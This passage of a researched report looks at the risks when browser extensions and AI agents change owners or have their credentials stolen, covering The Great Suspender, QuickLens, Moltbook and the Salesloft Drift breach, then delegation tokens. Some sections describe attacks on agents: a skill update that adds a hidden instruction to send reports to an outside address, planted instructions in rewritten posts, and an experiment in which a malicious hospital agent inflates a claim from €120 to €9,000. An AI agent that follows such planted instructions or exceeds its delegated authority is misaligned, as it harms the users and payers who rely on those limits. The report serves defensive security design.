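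In October 2020 the new owner published an update, version 7.1.8, that did not match the public code and had no list of changes. The update downloaded and ran a script from an outside server. The server's address looked like that of Open Web Analytics, a legitimate tool for measuring web traffic, and anyone who opened the script directly received a harmless copy of that tool. Shortly before the update, the owner had made small changes to the extension that justified asking for permission to intercept web requests.

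A few volunteers investigated the script. They showed that it was only posing as Open Web Analytics and concluded that it was malicious, but they never established exactly what it did. McConnell reports suspicions of advertising fraud and fears that it collected passwords and login cookies.

Microsoft Edge reacted first. *The Great Suspender*, an incident record from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, cites a news article of 23 November 2020 that said Edge was flagging the extension as malware. The owner soon published version 7.1.9 without the suspicious code. However, the malicious version had apparently switched off automatic updates, so most installations kept it. Users who discovered the problem tended to install a safe copy and leave the discussion, which made the warnings harder for others to find.

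Google removed the extension from the store and from users' browsers on 4 February 2021, about four months after the harmful update and a month after news outlets reported it. Many users lost their suspended tabs. The store signature was valid throughout, but the published package differed from the public code, which exposed the new owner. The store could have checked for this difference in October.

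### QuickLens and the sales of 2024–2026

QuickLens let users search anything on their screen with Google Lens, Google's image-recognition service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its developer offered it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. It had about 7,000 users by the time a new owner appeared on the listing on 1 February 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*, it had also held a Featured badge.

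The new owner published a malicious update on 17 February. The search tool still worked, but the extension now removed security headers, which are instructions that websites send to browsers to block certain attacks. It also requested new code from an outside server every five minutes. It stored this code as text, then created an invisible image on each page and ran the text as code when the image loaded. A reviewer who read the extension's files would have found only a function that creates images. eSecurity Planet reports that the update expanded the extension's permissions and that researchers found it stealing data from cryptocurrency wallets.

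ShotBird, a screenshot tool from the same developer, had 800 users and also passed to a new owner in early 2026. It then showed fake Chrome update messages that led Windows users to install malware, and it recorded what they typed into web forms. The Hacker News reports an assessment that the same attacker was behind both extensions.

LayerX, a browser security company, found eight more extensions whose owner on record changed before they turned malicious. The extensions fetched instructions from outside servers and followed them to rewrite web pages, for instance by replacing a login form. One was advertised as an AI design tool.

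| Extension | Installs or users | New owner | Malicious version | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InteractiveFics | 3,000 | 21 Sep 2025 | 25 Sep 2025 | 4 |
| PhotoExpress Editor | 5,000 | 19 Jul 2025 | 30 Jul 2025 | 11 |
| PaperPanda | 100,000 | 25 Sep 2024 | 11 Oct 2024 | 16 |
| QuickLens | 7,000 | 1 Feb 2026 | 17 Feb 2026 | 16 |
| SnapConnect for Chrome | 2,000 | 19 Jul 2025 | 16 Aug 2025 | 28 |
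| Internet Archive Saver | 2,000 | 19 Jul 2025 | 22 Aug 2025 | 34 |
| Extension Canva for Chrome (Design, Art & AI Editor) | 1,000 | 23 Jul 2025 | 27 Aug 2025 | 35 |
| Vytal | 40,000 | 13 Dec 2024 | 7 Feb 2025 | 56 |
| CapCut Video Editor & Downloader | 6,000 | 14 Apr 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 | 134 |

In LayerX's eight cases, somebody registered the attack server's web address between 2 and 11 days before the malicious version came out, which suggests planning. LayerX says the extensions "requested no special permissions", so Chrome's rule about new permissions would probably not have protected their users. A month of extra checks after each transfer would have covered five of the nine extensions in the table, but an attacker who knew about the checks could wait longer.

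### How many sales do harm?

These cases do not show how risky a typical sale is, because researchers selected them after the extensions had turned malicious. The eight extensions on LayerX's list would represent 40% of transfers if the store had 20 in that period, but only 0.04% if it had 20,000.

Measuring the risk would require a list of all transfers in some period, including harmless ones. Researchers could follow each extension for a year and compare it with similar extensions that kept their owner. They would also need to separate sales from routine transfers like those of CB, who had a new email address, and Morgaut, who was handing an extension over to a colleague. Google is well placed to do this study because it processes the transfer requests.

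Figures for malicious extensions in general don't measure how often extensions turn harmful after a sale. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions launched between 1 January and 15 September 2025 and reports 154 newly identified malicious ones, or 2.8%. That is a rate for new extensions, whether or not anyone sold them. Extensions can also turn harmful without a sale. Malwarebytes' *"Sleeper" browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) describes developers who ran clean extensions for years, built up millions of installs and then turned them into spyware themselves.

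Some sales have outcomes between harmless and malicious. Dark Mode Google Docs had about 500,000 installs when it added an advertising banner, shortly after an ownership change. In *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change*, Mosajjal compared the versions before and after and found that the banner sent only its own identifier and the time. The code that ran on web pages had not changed. Users might object to the banner, but Mosajjal found no evidence of stolen passwords.

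The finances of browser extensions give some reason to be suspicious of buyers. According to Krebs on Security's *Is Your Browser Extension a Botnet Backdoor?* (2021), popular extensions take a lot of work to maintain and earn their developers little. A company called Infatica offered developers $15 to $45 a month per 1,000 active users to include code that sent its customers' web traffic through those users' browsers. An extension with 50,000 users, the minimum Infatica sought, would earn $750 to $2,250 a month. A developer who accepts such an offer keeps the listing, so a check for new owners would not detect the deal.

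### What the stores changed

After the Great Suspender case, Google promoted Manifest V3, rules that ban extensions from running code loaded from a remote server. McConnell expected this to make similar malware easier to find, but not to stop every harmful buyer. The QuickLens case supports that expectation, since the extension's new owner still delivered code from a server by disguising it as part of an image.

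Google announced further changes to the Chrome Web Store in 2026. From 1 August, developers must tell users if, after installation, they change how they handle data (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). A criminal will ignore this rule, but it gives Google a clear reason to remove an extension like QuickLens without having to prove theft. Ratings will also give more weight to recent reviews, and Google will end the Featured badge later in the year (Bay, 2026, *Chrome Web Store updates*), so a buyer will inherit less of an extension's reputation. However, neither announcement mentions a change of owner, and recent reviews can only warn people after somebody has noticed a problem.

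Mozilla has treated a change of owner as a warning sign since at least January 2015. In *Add-on ownership changes need to be indicated to reviewers / admins*, jorgev requested a way to watch future releases of add-ons that had changed owners, and Mozilla marked the request as fixed that month. The change alerted Mozilla's reviewers but not users. Under Mozilla's *Add-on Policies*, users should also not encounter unexpected features after installation.

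Mozilla employee sfink made a stronger proposal, suggesting that all of an extension's permissions be revoked when its owner changes and that the user be asked to grant them again. Mozilla's ideas forum lists this as a "New idea", so it is not a rule. Users can install Under New Management, an extension that alerts them when another extension changes owner, according to Android Authority.

Asking users again would give them a choice before the new owner's first update, but many would probably click "accept", especially if most transfers are harmless. This would work better if the store also held the update until a reviewer had compared it with the old owner's last version. The reviewer would need to reject any function that fetches and runs remote instructions, even if the server is sending nothing harmful at the time of review. Honest buyers would have to wait a little longer for their first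 release. Neither measure would help if the seller had passed on the account itself.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

An agent's customers are in a similar position to The Great Suspender's users, but a buyer may find an agent even easier to change than an extension, because an agent that runs on its operator's servers needs no update on the customer's side. The buyer can change the agent's instructions, and customers will see different behaviour the same day.

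Changes to a hosted agent are also harder to identify afterwards than changes to an extension. Mosajjal could compare two copies of Dark Mode Google Docs file by file, but a hosted agent's customers can see only its messages and actions, unless their contract entitles them to logs or advance notice.

A malicious extension mainly harms the people who installed it, but a sold agent can also harm others. For example, it can run up debts with a supplier, like the mill that gave the bakery's agent a credit limit.

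A store can withdraw an extension from all users at once, as Google did in February 2021. No administrator can do this for an agent registered on a blockchain, and an agent that deals directly with customers may not be in any store. Removal from one store also does not always lead to removal from another. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) found 11 malicious extensions on Edge's store that Google had already removed from Chrome's. They had stayed available for another 551 days on average and affected almost 134,000 users.

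*OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes stricter transfer rules for agent registries than Chrome's. The former controller must authorise a transfer, the new controller must confirm it, and the registry or a governance process must verify it. Until then, questions about updates and revocation are decided on the former controller's evidence. The records distinguish proposed transfers from approved ones and show when the directory servers reflect the change. This would prevent the problem on Edge, where an old name can remain after the transfer is complete. The paper presents these steps as requirements that existing software may not yet fully support, and they cover only transfers that the parties report.

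Agent skills resemble extensions more closely than whole agents do. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads to do a particular task. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) notes that skills, like extensions, come from a community of developers and often have broad permissions. But a browser restricts what extensions can do, while skills can act on the whole computer and with more autonomy. A buyer could therefore do more damage with one update to a popular skill than with one update to a popular extension.

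Tool servers, which give agents access to functions such as search or email, carry a similar risk. The Hacker News reports that one extension, Chrome MCP Server, posed as an AI automation tool but gave attackers remote control. The report does not mention a sale, so the case shows only what a harmful tool can do.

Scanning a skill's code is not enough, because the harmful part may be in plain language. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) points out that the risk can lie in a skill's instructions or in the conditions that trigger it. A new maintainer could add a sentence telling the agent to send a copy of each report to an outside address, without changing any code. An organisation can guard against this by fixing the version of each skill it has checked and rereading the instructions before it accepts an update. This works even if nobody announces a new maintainer.

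## Stolen agent credentials: Moltbook and Salesloft Drift

A thief can copy an agent's credential without the operator's consent, and the operator may not notice. In two incidents in 2025 and 2026, outsiders could get the credentials of many agents or their customers at once. Researchers showed that anyone could have taken over any account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no takeover has been confirmed. In the Salesloft Drift case, attackers used stolen tokens to copy companies' customer records.

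### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents write the posts and comments. Each agent identified itself with an API key. The founder said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that supplies ready-made databases. Sites that use Supabase usually put a public key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. This is safe if the developer also writes access rules that limit which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave access to the whole database. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site. They queried the database for agents' names and API keys and got them in readable form.

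The database held tokens for about 1.5 million agents. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI API keys, so the leak also exposed accounts at an unrelated company. One exposed agent, KingMolt, had 502,223 points of karma, Moltbook's measure of reputation. Anyone who copied its key could have posted as KingMolt and used that reputation.

Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, because nothing stopped an owner from registering agents in a loop. Most of the agents were probably idle. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a later collection of more than 4 million posts.

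Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the tables of agents and owners at 23:29, but at 00:31 the researchers found that they could still change posts, and confirmed it by replacing the text of a live post with a note about their test. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44 and secured the last exposed tables at 01:00. For 75 minutes after the first fix, a stranger could no longer read an agent's key but could still rewrite its posts.

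Rewriting an agent's post did not require that agent's token, so cancelling the token would not have prevented it. The post would have kept its author's name, and other agents would have read the new text, including any planted instructions, as that author's work.

### Possible and actual misuse

Wiz reports no misuse, but says the exposure calls into question the integrity of every post, vote and karma score from that period. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had also found the flaw independently, and 404 Media published a story about it.

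Huamani (2026) wrote in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be posing as AI on the site. That is weak evidence of stolen tokens, because a person could register an agent and write its posts by hand. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of the site's posts, notes that Moltbook did not check whether an agent ran on its own or was operated by a human. The absence of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that no tokens were stolen, since a post made with a stolen token looks the same as any other post by that agent.

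Moltbook reportedly went offline and reset every agent's API key. The site restarted on 3 February. A reset works only if the site can give each new key to the right person, and the old key can't prove who that is because a thief may have it too. Moltbook could instead identify owners by the accounts they had used to claim their agents on the social network X. It also needed to replace the "claim tokens" used to establish ownership, which were in the same table as the API keys.

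### Moltbook under Meta

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), written within three weeks of the launch, prematurely describes the platform as largely wound down by 6 February. By 29 March the site reported 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments. Meta had bought it by then, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

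Moltbook changed its terms of service within days of Meta's purchase. Digital Today reports that the new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do, whereas the old terms had put responsibility on the agents. Meta reportedly also cancelled every API key in March and required human verification before issuing a new one. By June the site listed about 207,000 human-verified agents out of 2.9 million registered.

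The purchase also gave Meta a way to influence agents it did not own. Moltbook's agents regularly download a file of instructions from the site and follow it. Simon Willison, a software developer, warned the day before the breach that the agents' owners had to hope the site's owner would never turn on them or be hacked. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), agents fetched the file every four hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

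*Form Without Function* compared activity before and after six changes to the site's instruction files. A new limit on comments had no visible effect, while new caps on agents in their first 24 hours coincided with an 88% drop in actions. There is no sign that Meta has abused its control of these files. But anyone who controls the server can try to direct the agents without using their keys, and checking an agent's credentials would not show that the server had a new owner. As with a skill, an agent's owner can pin the file to one version and read any update before accepting it.

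### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, bought Drift in 2024, according to The Record. Many customers used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, the service where they kept their sales and support records. An administrator approved the connection once, and Salesforce issued tokens that Drift stored and presented with each request.

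The customers' tokens were therefore stored on Salesloft's servers. The security firm SpecterOps argues in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that most customers saw Drift as just another approved app and did not realise that a break-in at Salesloft would expose their own records. Customers who had approved Drift before 2024 were also relying on a company that had since changed owners, though the acquisition may have played no part in the breach.

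In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Salesloft said attackers had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attackers copied code, added a guest user, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. SpecterOps says Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled the GitHub account could also get into the cloud. When Salesloft published its account of the breach in September, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub or why the tokens were in Drift's cloud environment.

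Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies between 8 August and at least 18 August. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Salesforce accepted the chatbot's tokens directly from them, so they didn't need to trick the chatbot or even use it.

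Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline of its own case. Together with the other accounts, it shows how late the defenders were:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift credential |
| 17 August | They export the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then delete the export job |
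| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and begins a full investigation |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised |
| 2 September | Cloudflare informs its affected customers |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores its connection with Salesloft, though not necessarily with Drift |

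Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The real number is probably between the two, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some affected companies may not have come forward.

### Where to keep the keys

Moltbook needed its agents' tokens only to recognise the agents, so it could have stored a hash of each token instead of the token itself. When an agent presented its token, the site would have hashed it and compared the result with the stored value. A thief who copied the table could not have used it to log in, because nobody can work back from the hash to a long random token. Hashing would not have fixed the write access, since an attacker who can change the table can insert the hash of a token they made up.

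Drift could not have done the same, because it needed usable tokens to present to Salesforce. One alternative is a vault, a separate program that holds the secrets and adds them to approved requests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends a vault for agents, so that keys never reach the AI model. It also recommends an inventory of each credential's owner, expiry date and method of replacement.

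A vault would have helped the Moltbook agents that sent each other OpenAI keys, since an agent cannot paste a key it has never seen. It would have been a weaker defence for Drift, because an intruder in Drift's cloud might have been able to make requests through the vault. The intruder would have needed continued access to that cloud, though, and Salesloft could have revoked it.

Keys on ordinary computers are also easy to steal. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes how malicious versions of Nx, a tool for programmers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. The malware used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets, which any program there could read.

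### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Moltbook's API keys were bearer tokens: whoever presents one gets in. The replay of Drift's tokens from the attackers' own machines worked for the same reason. A key-bound token also requires the client to prove that it holds a particular private key. In DPoP ("Demonstrating Proof of Possession"), an extension of OAuth, the client signs a short statement for each request, and the token contains a hash of the matching public key. The server's checks are roughly:

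```
bearer token:     the token is valid
key-bound token:  the token is valid
                  and Verify(public key, statement) = valid
                  and H(public key) = the hash in the token
                  and the statement is recent and names this request
```

A thief who has only the token fails the second check. If the thief also copies a signed statement, that statement soon expires and works only for the request it was signed for.

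On Moltbook, this would have kept the private keys on the owners' machines, so a database leak would have revealed only public keys. As with hashing, an attacker with write access could still have replaced a public key or edited posts.

For Drift, the benefit of binding tokens to a private key would have depended on where Salesloft kept the key. *The Salesloft incident* (2025), by the identity company Okta, presents DPoP as an answer to the reuse of stolen tokens, the central problem in the attack. But the attackers took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, and they could have taken the private key too if it had been stored with them. Binding would have helped if the key had been in hardware that signs without releasing it. The service that receives the token must also be able to check that the sender holds the key.

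Accepting connections only from approved internet addresses is a simpler control with better evidence behind it. Okta, a Drift customer, had set up Salesforce this way, and the attackers failed when they tried a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address. They succeeded at Cloudflare with the same kind of token. In *First Drift, now Gainsight*, Okta reports that attackers stole tokens from another business app, Gainsight, from late October 2025, and that Okta again escaped.

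CyberScoop reports that few companies do this because somebody has to set up the list by hand, with information from every supplier in the chain. Such a list is also less suitable for agents on home computers, whose addresses change. It would not have stopped the attackers if they had sent their requests through Drift's own servers.

### Short lifetimes and rotation

OAuth often uses two tokens. The access token gives access to the data and expires fairly soon, and the refresh token is used to obtain a new one. The Drift attackers stole both kinds, so a short lifetime for access tokens would not have kept them out for long. Replacing the refresh token every time the client uses it helps more. If Drift and a thief both present the same refresh token, the service can detect the reuse and cancel the connection.

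Some agent protocols let developers decide how long tokens last. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A recommends short-lived tokens but does not enforce them. Developers may want longer-lived tokens because an agent can pause in the middle of a job and resume hours later. In the paper's example, a thief could use a stolen token to repeat a hotel booking.

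After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its third-party connections every week. The attackers waited about four and a half days between their first login and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance (4.5 / 7) of falling between the two. This helps, but the export took only three minutes, so an attacker who started it right after logging in would finish before almost any scheduled replacement. Replacing secrets also fails if the attacker can still read the new ones where they are stored. Moltbook had to close its database before it reset the tokens, or anyone could have read the new ones.

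### Revocation

Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel Drift's Salesforce tokens for all customers at once, so 700 organisations did not each have to find the right setting. But the two companies acted three days after the attackers had taken Cloudflare's data, and Cloudflare did not learn why the tokens had been cancelled for another three days. A revocation notice should tell the customer why the connection stopped, so the customer can start looking for stolen data the same day.

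The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of accounts on 9 August. It then revoked those tokens. When one token is known to have been stolen, it is safer to assume that everything stored with it was stolen too.

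Okta supports a standard under which connected services would warn each other of a compromise and revoke tokens. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents' access to tools, requires revocation to take effect immediately, both when an agent looks up the available tools and when it uses one. Either would have shortened the delay between detecting the Drift theft and cutting off access, but not the time it took to detect the theft.

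Cancelling a stolen token does not recover the data already taken with it. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted into messages. These tokens would have kept working after Drift lost its access. Cloudflare replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity linked to them.

### Logs under the wrong name

Larsen and colleagues advised companies to check their Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". The thieves used Drift's credential, so the logs recorded their requests under that name. Anyone who read only the names would have concluded that Drift had exported the support cases, and might have held Salesloft accountable for an action its software never took. Losing the tokens was a separate failure, for which Salesloft may still have to answer.

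Cloudflare distinguished the intruders from Drift by other details, such as their internet addresses and the names of their software, which included TruffleHog, a tool that searches for secrets. These clues have limits, because a program can be set to report any name and a thief can rent a server almost anywhere. The attackers had deleted their export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Logs are more useful if they also record which token and key signed each request, and if nobody can delete them with the agent's own credential.

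After a theft, a company should treat every entry under the stolen credential as uncertain from the earliest date the thief could have had it. For Drift's customers, that means entries from at least 8 August until the revocation on 20 August. For Moltbook, it means every agent's entries from the launch until the reset. If an agent posted a libel in that first week, both its owner and the victim would struggle to prove who wrote it.

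## Delegated authority when an authorised agent misbehaves

At Moltbook and Salesloft, the danger came from outsiders with copied credentials. An agent can also do harm with authority that someone gave it. For example, a hospital's agent might have permission to claim €120 from a patient's insurer but claim €9,000. To catch this, the insurer has to check what the patient allowed as well as who sent the claim. A new operator who quietly takes over the hospital's agent could overclaim in the same way.

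### What the receiving party should be able to verify

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) write in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has given it the permissions it needs. Their design uses three tokens. One describes the user and comes from an identity provider, such as the company behind a "log in with" button. Another describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which sets the limits of the task and refers to the other two, for example by their hashes. Attaching it to a different user or agent would break the match.

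This design's list of things to verify does not include the agent's operator. The agent's owner controls its keys, so after the agent is sold, it could still appear to services to be acting for the seller until the seller revokes the delegation token or the token expires.

Many agents do not even have a delegation token. They log in as their users, and a service's records do not distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens that name both parties. In simplified form, such a token might contain:

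```
sub:    maria@example.com            (who granted the authority)
act:    claims-agent-17              (which agent is using it)
scope:  submit one claim, at most €120
exp:    18:00 today
```

If the agent submits a wrong claim, the insurer can tell it apart from one Maria typed herself. But the token identifies the agent as "claims-agent-17" and looks the same whichever company runs the agent.

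An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent. Authority should then narrow, or at least not grow, at each hop:

```
Maria's permissions ⊇ first agent's permissions ⊇ second agent's permissions
```

South describes two ways to enforce this. With OAuth Token Exchange, the first agent asks a central server for a narrower token to give to the second. The server can apply one policy to everyone and makes tokens easier to revoke, but each request takes time. With token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the first agent adds the restrictions itself, without contacting anyone. This is faster, but a token already passed on is hard to revoke.

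Agents often give each other instructions in ordinary language, which can be misunderstood. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent reply with a precise version of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, for the user or the first agent to approve. A dishonest agent could still agree to the limits and ignore them, so the system that holds the data has to enforce them too.

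### The reimbursement experiment

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested how well a chain of agents can protect a user's limits. The researchers, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, built a health insurance process with invented data. A client program starts the request, and the Patient Agent specifies the maximum amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment and action that it authorises. The Hospital Agent validates the claim and forwards it to the Insurance Agent, which makes the decision. The Insurance Agent therefore receives the patient's authority only through the Hospital Agent.

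The agents communicate through A2A. Donno and colleagues ran the process with four levels of protection, each of which added something to the one before:

- **C0** had no added security checks.
- **C1** added a signed statement about the agent making the current request.
- **C2** added authorisation evidence that travels along the whole chain. It contains a hash of what the patient authorised, the list of delegations, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
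- **C3** added a new signature by the sending agent on every request.

The signatures in C1 and C3 use a separate key pair for each agent. The evidence in C2 uses an HMAC, a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Checking an HMAC requires the same key as making one, so every agent that created or checked the evidence held the same key.

The researchers then tried 15 attacks from five families:

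| Family | What the attacker did | Rejected | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Posed as another agent | 1 of 1 | The signature did not match the claimed sender |
| Request integrity | Changed the text, the statement about the caller or the attached evidence | 3 of 3 | The contents no longer matched the signed request |
| Authorisation | Changed the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action | 5 of 5 | The details no longer matched the hash in the evidence |
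| Delegation | Added an unexpected agent, changed the destination or widened the permissions | 2 of 3 | The list of agents was wrong; nothing stopped the wider permissions |
| Freshness | Reused a request, reused the evidence or presented expired evidence | 3 of 3 | Used numbers and the expiry time |

In the attack that succeeded, the researchers added the power to approve reimbursements to the permissions the Patient Agent had passed to the Hospital Agent. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but did not compare their permissions. The researchers were testing one component. In the full system, an outsider without the shared key could not have made the change, because the HMAC check would have failed.

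Full protection took a median of 5.1 milliseconds of local processing and increased the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes. That overhead is small for an insurance claim, although the time excludes network delays. The researchers also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. The software does the same thing each time, so these repetitions are little evidence of how it would handle a different attack. The prototype also used a fixed chain of agents and could not replace or revoke keys, which an operator would need to do in a handover.

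### A claim raised from €120 to €9,000

In a separate experiment, the Hospital Agent itself was malicious. It had its own signing key and the shared HMAC key, both of which it needed for its normal work.

1. It received a valid authorisation for at most €120.
2. It changed the limit to €9,000 and computed a new hash of the authorisation.
3. It added its own genuine entry to the list of delegations and computed a new HMAC with the shared key.
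4. It wrote a new statement about itself and signed the request with its own key.

The Insurance Agent accepted the claim. An attacker who had only changed the amount would have failed, as in the table above, but the Hospital Agent could also remake the evidence that was supposed to expose the change. Every check passed:

| Check | What it established | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the request | The Hospital Agent's key signed exactly this request | Whether the patient had agreed to it |
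| Statement about the caller | The caller was the Hospital Agent | Who was running the Hospital Agent |
| HMAC on the evidence | Someone with the shared key made the evidence | Which of the key's holders made it |
| Hash of the authorisation | The evidence and the request had the same limit | That the Hospital Agent had changed both |
| List of delegations | The expected agents were in the expected order | Whether authority had grown on the way |
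| Patient Agent's signed context | The original context was unchanged | The amount, which was not part of that context |

The signature and the statement about the caller correctly identified the Hospital Agent, which was a legitimate member of the chain. But anyone with the HMAC key can produce a valid HMAC, so the insurer's software could not distinguish evidence that the hospital had rewritten from evidence from the patient.

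The signatures would still help in a dispute. The Patient Agent's request to the Hospital Agent carried its own signature, which covered the €120 limit. If either side had kept that request, an investigator could compare it with the one the insurer received and see where the amount changed. The Hospital Agent could not forge a request for €9,000 from the patient, because it did not have the patient's signing key.

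Donno and colleagues modelled a dishonest participant, not a change of operator, but a substituted operator could take the same four steps because it would hold the Hospital Agent's genuine keys. The dispute would then be harder to settle, because the investigator would trace the signature to the hospital even if somebody else was running its agent. The shared key also makes a handover riskier, because a buyer who received it could rewrite the limits in any claim that reached the agent. To shut out a former operator, all the other participants would have to replace their copies of the key.

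#### How to protect the original limit

The simplest remedy is for the Patient Agent to sign the limit with its private key and for the insurer to receive that signature. The Hospital Agent can read and forward a signed limit of €120 but cannot produce one of €9,000. Alternatively, each agent can sign a statement of what it passes on, and the insurer can check that no agent passed on more than it received.

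Macaroons achieve something similar with a chain of HMACs. The insurer would keep a root key and issue a token, and each new restriction would use the previous code as its key:

```
code 0 = HMAC(root key, token number)
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "at most €120")
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "only for this treatment")
```

The Hospital Agent would receive code 1, from which it could compute code 2 but not code 0, so it could add a restriction but not remove the €120 limit. The insurer, which has the root key, could recompute the whole chain. Donno and colleagues recommend designs of this kind but did not test them, and they note that these need more work on keys, credentials or policies.

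These remedies limit what a new operator can do, but they do not reveal that the operator has changed. If 500 patients had each approved claims of up to €120, a dishonest operator of the Hospital Agent could still claim €60,000 for treatment that never took place. Someone who took over the Patient Agent could do more, because that agent's signature creates the authority. They could use it to sign a new limit of €9,000, and the insurer would find nothing wrong.

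### Should a grant survive a change of operator?

Suppose the hospital hands its claims agent to a billing company. If the patients granted permission to the agent's key, the permission continues and no patient hears about the change. If they granted it to the hospital by name, the permission lapses and the billing company has to ask the patients for a new one.

There is a good case for letting the grant continue, because a lapse on the day of the handover could leave hundreds of claims half finished, and most patients would probably approve the new operator anyway. But they agreed to share medical details with a hospital they knew. If the grant transfers with the key, they lose the chance to refuse the billing company.

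When an agent changes hands, a grant to its old operator lapses in practice only if somebody checks who runs the agent now. Naming the hospital in a token does nothing if the insurer's software checks only the key. The insurer has to identify the current operator, and a registry will be correct only if someone has reported the handover. An expiry date limits the damage from an unreported handover. If patients renew their permission every 30 days, an unreported operator can use each grant for at most 30 days.

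Tying grants to names can also give the wrong result. A hospital that changes its legal name might lose its grants even though the same staff still run the agent. If the company that owns the hospital were sold, the grants would continue under new control because the hospital's name had stayed the same.

A grant of permission to spend money, read private records or delegate further should name the operator and pause at a handover until the person who gave it confirms it. In the meantime, the agent could answer questions about existing claims but not submit new ones. Permission to look up a clinic's opening hours can safely transfer with the key, since a new operator could do little harm with it.

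The pause also has to reach any agents the first one has delegated to. South calls revocation along such a chain a largely unsolved problem. One partial answer is for services to send each other warnings through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. A handover could trigger such a warning if the old or new operator reported it. Another is to let a credential work only a fixed number of times, which limits how often it can be misused if revocation comes late. South also advises companies to manage changes of ownership through standards such as SCIM, which synchronises accounts and access rights as employees join, move or leave. That would record the new owner in a company's own systems, but would not settle whether a customer's permission should continue.

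### Looking up authority at each use

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a permanent record of what someone granted and checking whether the grant is still valid each time the agent wants to use it. The grant then doesn't need to carry its own proof that it is still valid. Blackburn, Hines and their colleagues are executives of ChainIT, the company whose system they describe.

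In one example, Jane, a finance director, lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. For each payment, the system checks that Jane still has the company's authority to delegate, that the payment is within the agent's limits, and that enough of the budget is left. It then issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. If two $4,000 payment requests arrive together when only $5,000 of the budget is left, the system reserves the money for one and refuses the other.

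This would probably have stopped the €9,000 claim, because the insurer would have found the €120 limit in the patient's record without having to trust the hospital's copy. But the insurer, the hospital and the patient would all have to rely on the service that keeps the record, and Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could compromise it.

The check can also be slightly out of date. For less risky payments, the system may use a saved report on whether the authority is still valid:

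```
current time − time of the report ≤ maximum age for this level of risk
```

If a permission check can be up to an hour old, an agent could keep using a cancelled permission for up to an hour. High-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, require a live check.

Each agent's registration lists its organisation and the responsible person or role. The agent keeps the same identifier when its keys change, so customers could follow it through a handover if the seller and buyer report it. If they don't, every new check will return the seller's details. Blackburn and colleagues also accept that the system would not stop a compromised agent that can still use its key, or authorised people who conspire. Their paper describes a design and reports no test results.

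### Tying a grant to a person's face

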